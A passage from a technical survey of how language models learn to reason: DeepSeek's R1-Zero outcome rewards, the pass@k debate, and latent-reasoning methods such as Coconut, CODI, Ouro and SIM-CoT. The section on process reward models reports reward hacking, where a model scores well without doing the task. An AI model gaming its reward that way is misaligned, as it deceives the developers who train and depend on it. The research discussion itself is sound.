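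Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. DeepSeek counted five to seven times as many reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", as at the start. Longer responses may account for part of that rise. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one response, the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and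 started again.

Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies on its own. The timing complicates that reading, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the increase in "wait".

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such behaviours as arising spontaneously, without being programmed. That is accurate for the reinforcement learning stage, but the base model had already seen a good deal of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and a large amount of mathematics and code. To test whether this exposure was necessary, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning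 model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. Exposure to a reasoning model's output was therefore not necessary, although human-written mathematics could still have supplied the same habits.

The size of the starting model also mattered. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0%, while a model of the same size reached 72.6% by imitating samples that DeepSeek had generated with its finished model, R1. The advantage of imitation for smaller models only partly weakens the case for outcome rewards, because outcome training had produced the ability that the smaller model copied.

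### The cost of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. A reward that depends only on the answer does not discourage this. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for language consistency:

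$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}},$$

counted over the chain of thought. Another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples followed, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and then a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
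|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| After fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After broader fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

After training on the readable examples, the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the dataset's small size. Later training made up the loss on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad problems, where R1 finished more than nine points below R1-Zero. This fits the hypothesis that human-style reasoning limits what a model finds, but the two models differ in too many ways for the scores to establish it.

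DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language grew steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores, a loss DeepSeek accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read. R1's training signal, unlike R1-Zero's, therefore depended partly on the written reasoning, which some researchers object to on safety grounds.

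The conversational examples also affect how to interpret R1's reasoning. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and gives three reasons for abandoning them. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, DeepSeek says a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that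 process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and that DeepSeek's failure with them does not prove the approach can't work.

Gao, Cheng and their colleagues observed padding and empty answers, which supports the third reason. But "inevitably" is too strong, because Cheng and colleagues prevented the collapse by supplying some correct answers. DeepSeek's objection also applies to any learned judge, including one that scores a whole response. When DeepSeek trained with its own helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and says that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem.

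### New abilities or better selection

Whether outcome training will find better methods than people would have written depends on what it adds to the base model. It might give the model new abilities, or it might make the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy in one attempt, or pass@1, rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, and the trained model solves only A.

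Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they found it with six training algorithms and concluded that RLVR sharpens the base model's preferences without extending what it can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues against this conclusion, but first sets out a plausible mechanism for it, which is that a model that never samples a correct solution never receives a reward for one. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. DeepSeek's own account is close to this view, with the base model generating plausible candidates and reinforcement learning picking out the good ones.

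In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model's responses account for the gain from RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it.

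So the base model could write nearly all of a successful solution once a few choices had set its direction. That supports the selection view, but the choices were not just ones the base model already preferred. Inserting its own most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave only 14.7%. A sampling method that strengthens the base model's preferences across whole responses helped on easier problems but did not consistently improve results on AIME. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices either. A borrowed token can also have a large effect, because all the text after it depends on it. The mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

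*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defends the opposite view, that training builds new chains of reasoning out of simpler skills. For example, if a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, it completes all ten 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it almost never produced the complete solution. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

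*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved some of these, but it could no longer solve some problems that it had solved before. The paper describes the newly solved problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all", but 256 failures don't prove that. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and might succeed in a second run without any training. In another experiment, which avoids this difficulty, restricting the updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's score, so the gains there outnumbered the losses.

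Another weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one more than a fifth of the time. One reply to Yue and colleagues therefore also checks whether the reasoning is valid, and argues that RLVR improves valid reasoning. If so, rewarding only the answer favours sound traces on average.

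Work from 2026 increasingly treats gains and losses as effects of the same training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* interprets a reversal as a sign that training has moved probability between problems, which does not imply a fixed ceiling. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to calculate how much pass@k falls for each gain in pass@1. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the trade-off to the model's internal representations, which stay largely unchanged during training. The model therefore relies on features that the base model already had and improves mostly on easy problems. It can learn hard problems, but then it forgets some easy ones. The newly solved problems can raise pass@k on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the model forgets little, but in heavily trained areas forgetting masks their effect.

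This makes the choice of training problems and the protection of rare successes as important as the reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for keeping a model able to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from retaining this ability, though the evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Denser feedback may also help. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which dense rewards reinforced rare but useful behaviours of the base model that sparse rewards did not.

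## The case for hidden reasoning trained by latent objectives

DeepSeek let training choose R1-Zero's steps, but the model still had to write them as text. Researchers who work on hidden reasoning want to drop that requirement too. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) argue in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that written steps show a model how to get from a question to its answer during training, and serve as scratch paper when the model is in use. Hidden states could replace the scratch paper, so a developer could train on written steps and still release a model that doesn't write them.

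### What writing costs

Every written token takes another full run through the model. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that much of this computation is wasted, because most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the sentence fluent while a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends about the same computation on each. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which language regions stay largely inactive while people reason. This is weak evidence about language models, which learned nearly everything they know from text.

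In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) add practical reasons. Hidden reasoning doesn't fill the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and it may not need special training data. Their looped model learned from ordinary text, though most other methods train on worked solutions. They also hope hidden reasoning will capture thinking that is hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning and physical intuition.

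Words also limit how much information passes from one step to the next. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has $2^{17}$ entries, so one token carries at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has a nominal capacity of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much.

A model can use only some of that capacity. The count treats every pattern of bits as a separate message, but two patterns carry different messages only if later layers respond to them differently. Those layers rescale and round their inputs, so changing the last bit of a few numbers usually doesn't change the output. Training also doesn't favor keeping distinctions that don't lower the loss. Weights similarly hold less knowledge than their bit count would allow. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter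 in both looped and ordinary models, although developers commonly keep each parameter as a 16-bit number.

The figure of 17 bits also understates what a written trace carries. After a model writes "102", later tokens can attend to the hidden states behind that token as well as to the token itself. But the chosen token is the only information that passes from the top layer back to the bottom. Hidden reasoning lets more through, though nobody can tell how much more from the size of the vector.

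Reasoning in hidden vectors could let a model keep several possibilities open. If a puzzle has four plausible first moves, a model that writes out its steps has to pick one, while a vector could represent all four with different weights. Whether trained models do this depends on what their objectives reward.

### Removing written steps a few tokens at a time

Deng and colleagues call their method stepwise internalisation. They start with a model that writes its steps, then delete tokens from the front of the chain as training goes on. When $s$ of the $m$ tokens in the chain $z$ have gone, the loss is

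$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln P_\theta(y,\ z_{s+1:m}\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the answer. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. It writes the digits of each number in reverse, because that order is easier to predict, so the full text is "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by "8 0 4". Deng and colleagues then drop the first 8, and the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". They drop the 4 next, and continue until only the answer remains.

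Each deletion changed the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser's running statistics on past gradients after each deletion. In about 2% of cases they also deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule, to make the next stage less abrupt. Deleting from the end of the chain worked less well, as did deleting twice as many tokens per pass through the data.

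With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none right. A version that wrote out its steps, typically in 246 tokens, got every problem right but took 11 times as long. With 11-digit numbers, the model couldn't learn to do all the steps without writing any out. A version that still wrote some of them was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

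The loss doesn't specify where in the network the model should do the work of the removed steps, or whether that work should resemble long multiplication. The method also adds no new place to do it, so once the steps are gone, the model has only one pass through its layers for each token of the answer.

### Feeding the last hidden state back in

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, provides that extra room by feeding the model's hidden states back in as inputs. They call each of these hidden states a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and a second marker returns it to text. They tried training a classifier to decide when to leave latent mode, but using a fixed number of continuous thoughts worked about as well.

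With one vector for each written step that training removes, the pens problem would go through four stages:

| Stage | What follows the question | What the loss scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 × 6 = 102; 102 − 4 = 98; 98 / 2 = 49; answer 49 | All three lines and the answer |
| 1 | $z_1$; 102 − 4 = 98; 98 / 2 = 49; answer 49 | The last two lines and the answer |
| 2 | $z_1, z_2$; 98 / 2 = 49; answer 49 | The last line and the answer |
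| 3 | $z_1, z_2, z_3$; answer 49 | The answer |

In general, with $c$ vectors for each step removed, the loss at stage $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\sum_{t\,\in\,s_{k+1},\dots,s_K,\,a}\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\ z_{1:kc},\ y_{<t}),$$

where $s_{k+1}$ to $s_K$ are the steps still in text and $a$ is the answer. At stage 1 the model has to begin its first written line with "102", and it has only the question and $z_1$ to work from. The gradient therefore pushes $z_1$ towards whatever makes "102" likely. That could be the product itself, or something else from which the next layers can work it out. By stage 3 no target contains 102 or 98. If the model finds a route from the question to 49 that uses neither number, its loss is just as low.

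Hao and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage. Their objective rewards a vector for helping to predict what comes later, not for compressing the sentence it replaced, so the model may find a better representation than language offers. However, training is slow because each vector depends on the ones before it. An example with $n$ vectors needs $n+1$ sequential runs through the model, whereas a model can train on every token of a written solution at once.

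Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on ProsQA, a logic task they designed. Each ProsQA question lists facts about invented categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus." The model has to find a chain of facts that connects a named individual to the right category, and most chains don't reach it.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
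|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages with no vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Coconut's stages with a filler token for each vector | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

The vectors help on the word problems, where Coconut beats a version trained in the same stages without them by more than 12 points, though it remains almost nine points behind written steps. On ProsQA, Coconut beats written steps by nearly 20 points with less than a third of the tokens, but removing the vectors lowers its score by only 1.5 points. So most of that gain comes from the staged removal of text, an idea from Deng and colleagues. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on their logic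 tasks.

Hao and colleagues also use ProsQA as evidence for parallel paths. They interrupted the hidden reasoning, made the model write its next step, and read off the probability of each option. In one problem, the individual belonged to four categories. After one vector, the most probable option was "lempus", at 0.33, with the rest of the probability spread over other options. After two vectors, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached from "grimpus" but not from "lempus". It could not have reached "rorpus" if it had committed to "lempus" after the first vector. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread widely after the first vector and concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues liken this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches at one level before going deeper.

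Any language model spreads probability over several next words when it is unsure, so such a spread doesn't establish that Coconut is following each branch. The model scored almost as well with the vectors removed, so it didn't need any search they carry out to answer most of these questions. The comparison with written reasoning also favors Coconut more than it appears to, because the written baseline learned from finished solutions and tended to invent a link when it reached a dead end. R1-Zero learned in text to check its work and try another approach, so a model that reasons in writing can abandon its first idea.

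Theory gives the parallel-path argument firmer support. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a result on graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether any route connects two points in a network. A Transformer can solve it in a number of latent steps proportional to the size of the network, while written reasoning would need a number that grows with the square of that size. For 100 points, that means roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Each vector can represent every point reached so far, and the next latent step extends all the routes together. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but Coconut's training may not find them on a given task.

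### Copying the state of a model that writes

Removing text in stages has a drawback that Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, set out to fix. If the model learns a poor vector at one stage, or forgets a good one later, the error carries into every stage that follows. CODI trains in a single stage. The same model serves as the teacher, which writes its steps, and as the student, which produces six vectors instead. The loss has three terms:

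$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha T+\beta S+\gamma D,\qquad D=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}|t_l-s_l|.$$

$T$ and $S$ are the ordinary text losses of the teacher and the student. The third term, $D$, compares the teacher's hidden state $t_l$ with the student's hidden state $s_l$ in each of the model's $M$ layers. It compares them at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues chose that token because earlier research suggested that the state just before an answer holds much of the information behind it. The gradient of $D$ passes only through the student's states, so they move towards the teacher's.

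In the pens problem, the teacher would be given "17 × 6 = 102" and "102 − 4 = 98" before the colon, but not the last line. Shen and colleagues leave out the final step because the teacher could otherwise copy "49" from it, and the state at the colon would then hold little besides the copied number. The student has to produce a similar state from the question and its six vectors. *SIM-CoT* describes this as supervision of the whole trajectory, which fits because CODI specifies where the hidden reasoning should end up, but not what any of the six vectors should hold or in what order.

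GPT-2 trained with CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for a version that wrote out its steps. Shen and colleagues call CODI the first hidden-reasoning method to match written reasoning on that benchmark. Six vectors and two markers replaced about three times as many tokens when the written steps were bare equations, and the model ran 2.7 times as fast. It ran 5.9 times as fast when the written steps were full sentences.

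CODI also did slightly better than written steps on three other sets of arithmetic problems. Shen and colleagues suggest that the student overfits less because it has no exact text to imitate. With Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model, written steps did better on all three sets. On SVAMP, which rewords elementary problems to catch superficial solving, CODI scored 61.1% and written steps 66.7%. If having no exact text to imitate does reduce overfitting, that wasn't enough to put CODI ahead at that size.

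### Running the same layers again

Coconut and CODI lengthen the sequence with vectors. A looped model leaves the sequence alone and spends more computation on each token. Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, in three parts. Two layers turn the text $x$ into a representation $e$, four layers form a core that runs $r$ times, and two more layers turn the result into next-token probabilities. The core starts from a random state $s_0$ and updates it by

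$$s_i=R(e,\ s_{i-1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,r.$$

Each pass receives $e$ again, which keeps the process tied to the question and helps it converge to the same result from different starting points. With 32 passes, the eight-layer model has an effective depth of 132 layers.

The loss is the usual one for predicting text, averaged over random numbers of passes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x_{\text{next}}\mid x,\ r)\big].$$

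Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes, $r$, from a distribution with a mean of about 32 and a long upper tail. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight passes. Because the number of passes varies unpredictably, the model has to keep its state close to a usable prediction and improve it with any further passes. The objective contains no worked solutions and doesn't specify what each pass should compute.

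On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 23% with four passes to 38% with 32. Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparable ordinary model on the same data. Early in training, after 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the ordinary model scored 1.8%. But Huginn used much more computation, roughly as much per token in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore favours looping for a developer who is short of memory or data, but doesn't settle which design makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

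Zhu and colleagues took looping to a larger scale with Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities. They trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, with four passes through the full stack of layers. Ouro can make a prediction after any pass, and a small gate estimates the probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping at pass $t$. The probability that the model first stops there is

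$$p(t)=\lambda_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j),$$

and the last pass takes whatever probability is left. The loss for one token weights the prediction at each exit by the probability of using it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p(t)\,\ell^{(t)}-\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t).$$

Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the loss on the next token after pass $t$, and the entropy $H$ is highest when all four exits are equally likely. Suppose the model is about to write "49", and its four passes give that token probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. If the gate's values at the first three passes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the weighted loss is about 0.57. Always using the last pass would lower it to 0.11. Without the entropy term, training would therefore push the gate towards the last pass. That pass would then receive most of the training signal and improve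 further, until the model used all four passes for every token.

In a later stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. If the latest pass lowered the loss by an amount $I$, the target probability of continuing is

$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(I-0.005)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the third pass lowers the loss by 0.41, so the target is almost exactly 1. The fourth pass gains nothing, and the target falls to 0.44. Since $I$ can't be negative, it never falls lower, so even a useless pass earns only a mild recommendation to stop.

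Every exit in Ouro has the same target, which is the next token of the text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small networks built for puzzles such as Sudoku, use a barer version of the same idea. They refine a hidden state over $N$ rounds and apply the answer loss after each one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\ln p_\theta(a\mid x,\ z^{(n)}).$$

On the pens problem, the target would be "49" after every round. Repeating the loss gives each round its own training signal, so the gradient doesn't have to travel back from the last round. But "102" is never a target, and a network that solved the whole problem in the first round and then did nothing would score perfectly.

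Zhu and colleagues report that the two Ouro models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping didn't help a model store more facts but greatly improved its ability to combine them. This result supports Geiping and colleagues' view that reusing a few layers favours general methods over memorised answers.

The claim that Ouro saves computation on easy tokens has held up less well. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all tokens exited after the second or third pass and almost none after the first. Neighbouring tokens usually exited after the same pass. The researchers attribute this to the entropy term, which Ouro applies to each token separately, rewarding the model for keeping every exit open even when the token is easy. They propose applying the term to the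 average over a batch, so that easy tokens can exit early as long as others exit later.

Early exits save no computation in the released version either. A later token that goes through four passes has to attend to fourth-pass data from every earlier token, so the program computes all four passes for every token. Mishra and colleagues instead let later tokens use the deepest data available, as Geiping and colleagues had already done with Huginn. In one test of this method, a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro scored an average of 62.3% on six difficult benchmarks with an average of 2.8 passes per generated token, compared with 62.1% using all four.

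Looping does not by itself shorten the text a model generates. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop requires another full run through the shared layers, and normally another set of stored attention data. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, counts 192 layer applications per token in the larger Ouro model, which has 48 distinct layers. Looping saves memory only on the weights. Looped models have also proved difficult to combine with outcome rewards. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), Ouro's developers got limited gains from reinforcement learning, partly because the fast software that generates practice attempts assumes that every token takes the same number of passes.

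### How hidden reasoning compares with written reasoning

GSM8K is the only test that most of these methods have in common. Each row below compares versions of the same model, so the final column shows the fraction of the benefit from written steps that hidden reasoning kept.

| Model and method | Answers only | Hidden | Written | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, stepwise internalisation | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
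| GPT-2 Medium, stepwise internalisation | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% | 67% |
| GPT-2 Small, CODI | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, stepwise internalisation | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, stepwise internalisation | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

The GPT-2 models kept a larger share than the bigger models trained by the same method. The bigger models gained more from writing their steps, and hidden reasoning didn't keep up. In 2026, Fan and colleagues likewise reported that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap widened with model size.

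Huginn does worst of all without text. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the answer and varied the number of passes. It scored 3.1% with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write its steps, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strict the marking was about the answer's format. Nobody had trained Huginn to skip written steps, so the test doesn't establish what a looped model could learn to do. Geiping and colleagues had also found that Huginn scored zero with written steps but only a single pass. Huginn needed both loops and written steps, and the loops mainly improved the computation behind each written token.

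Developers of strong looped models have reached the same conclusion in practice. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on written reasoning to make the versions they compare on advanced mathematics and science. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which unconfirmed press reports describe as a looped model, also writes a chain of thought.

The savings reported so far come from short problems. The worked solutions in Deng and colleagues' GSM8K data run to about 20 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 65,536 tokens for a response. The case for hidden reasoning is strongest for chains of that length, because they take the longest to write, but none of these comparisons replaced a chain anywhere near as long. Coconut and CODI also produce their vectors one after another, so a chain that needed thousands of them would bring back much of the delay.

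Fan and colleagues' system, LOTUS, addresses that delay by refining all its latent positions together over a few loops. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it scored within a point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did better on average on other mathematics sets. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than writing equations and 6.9 times faster than writing sentences. But LOTUS doesn't rely on a latent objective. Each latent position has a token from the worked solution as its target, and performance fell when Fan and colleagues removed that supervision.

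## The case for step-level supervision of hidden reasoning

A developer who has worked solutions can use them to specify what each latent step should hold, and still release a model that writes only its answer. Supporters of this approach accept that hidden reasoning is quicker than written reasoning, but they want to supervise its content. Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, but neither assigns a written step to each latent step.

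### One decoder, one step at a time

*SIM-CoT* (September 2025) begins with a failure in Coconut. As the number of latent steps rose from one to four, accuracy on school mathematics generally improved. With five, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. To find out why, the researchers passed each latent vector through the model's output layer and looked at the eight most probable tokens. In a model that had not collapsed, these included both numbers and operators such as plus and minus. In the collapsed model they were nearly all numbers, so the vectors no longer indicated which operations to perform. The vectors had also become almost identical, with an average distance of 4.21 between them, compared with 28.34 in a five-step run that did not fail.

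*SIM-CoT* attributes the collapse to a lack of supervision for individual steps. The healthy five-step run suggests the weaker conclusion that Coconut's loss allows a collapse but does not make it inevitable.

The proposed remedy, also called SIM-CoT, fixes a number $K$ of latent steps in advance and produces the vectors $z_1$ to $z_K$ one after another, as Coconut does. During training, a decoder with the same architecture as the model receives $z_k$ and has to reproduce the text of the $k$-th written step. If that step consists of the tokens $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2},\dots$, the loss is

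$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\ln p_\phi(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\ y_{k,<t}),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's weights. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary answer loss. The gradient runs back through the decoder into $z_k$, and from there into the model that produced it. After training, the developers remove the decoder, so the finished model runs as fast as it would have without one.

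On the pens problem, the decoder would have to write "17 × 6 = 102" from $z_1$, "102 − 4 = 98" from $z_2$ and "98 / 2 = 49" from $z_3$. It receives neither the question nor the other vectors, so $z_2$ has to convey 102, 4 and the subtraction. A vector that held only numbers would produce a high loss at the minus sign, which discourages the kind of collapse seen in Coconut. However, $z_1$ does not have to encode 102 if the decoder can multiply. Training supplies the decoder with the correct earlier tokens of each step, so it already has "17 × 6 =" when it has to produce "102".

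The developer therefore specifies the content and order of the steps, but not how each vector encodes its step or what else the vector holds.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, as *SIM-CoT* reports it.

| Model and base method | Without step targets | With step targets | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
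| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Step targets improve Coconut a great deal, and on GPT-2 they raise its score above that of written reasoning. The gains over CODI are smaller and depend on which CODI results are the baseline. Compared with Shen and colleagues' own CODI results, which were higher than the reruns in the table, adding step targets lowers the score by about a point on GPT-2 and raises it by half a point on the 1B Llama model. Step targets also do not close the gap with written steps at larger sizes, where the 8B model remains 7.6 points behind. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the 8B model averages 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for written steps, but CODI alone had already reached 64.4%.

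The evidence on stability is more favourable. With step targets, GPT-2 trained stably with up to eight latent steps, although the paper plots only the best result for each setting, which would hide some variation between runs. But for the 1B Llama model, using a 3B or 8B decoder lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 52.7% that CODI reached without a decoder. *SIM-CoT* suggests that a larger decoder represents text differently and so fits the smaller model poorly.

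### Scoring all the steps in parallel

SIM-CoT still produces its vectors one after another. LOTUS, the looped model that Fan and colleagues published in June 2026, produces them together and needs no separate decoder. It places six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question, one block for each step of a solution. All 150 positions pass through the model at once, and their hidden states then return as inputs for the next loop:

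$$h^{(t)}=f_\theta\big(E+h^{(t-1)}\mid x\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,R.$$

Here $E$ holds learned starting vectors, $x$ is the question and $R$ is 6. After the last loop, the model's ordinary output layer converts the state at each position into token probabilities. The step loss compares position $j$ of block $i$ with the $j$-th token of written step $i$, which the formula calls $T_{i,j}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\ln p_\theta(T_{i,j}\mid x),$$

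where $N$ is the number of tokens in the written steps. Positions left over at the end of a short step have no target. In a further run, the model predicts the answer from the question and the final hidden states, which gives the second part of the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}+\lambda_{\text{step}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

The weight $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ sets how much the written steps count. On the pens problem, one position in the first block would have "102" as its target. Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, the output layer isn't given the correct "17 × 6 =" first, so the model has to compute the product during its loops.

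Fan and colleagues argue that scoring each position separately need not mix tokens from different valid solutions, because the loops compute all the hidden states jointly and the answer loss favours combinations of states from which the model can reach the right answer.

Using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they compared several ways of supervising the same looped design:

| Supervision added to the answer loss | GSM8K accuracy |
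|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| CODI's comparison with a teacher's hidden state | 64.4% |
| Step tokens, scored after every loop | 68.2% |
| Step tokens, scored after the last loop | 70.0% |
| Step tokens, scored through a separate decoder | 69.9% |

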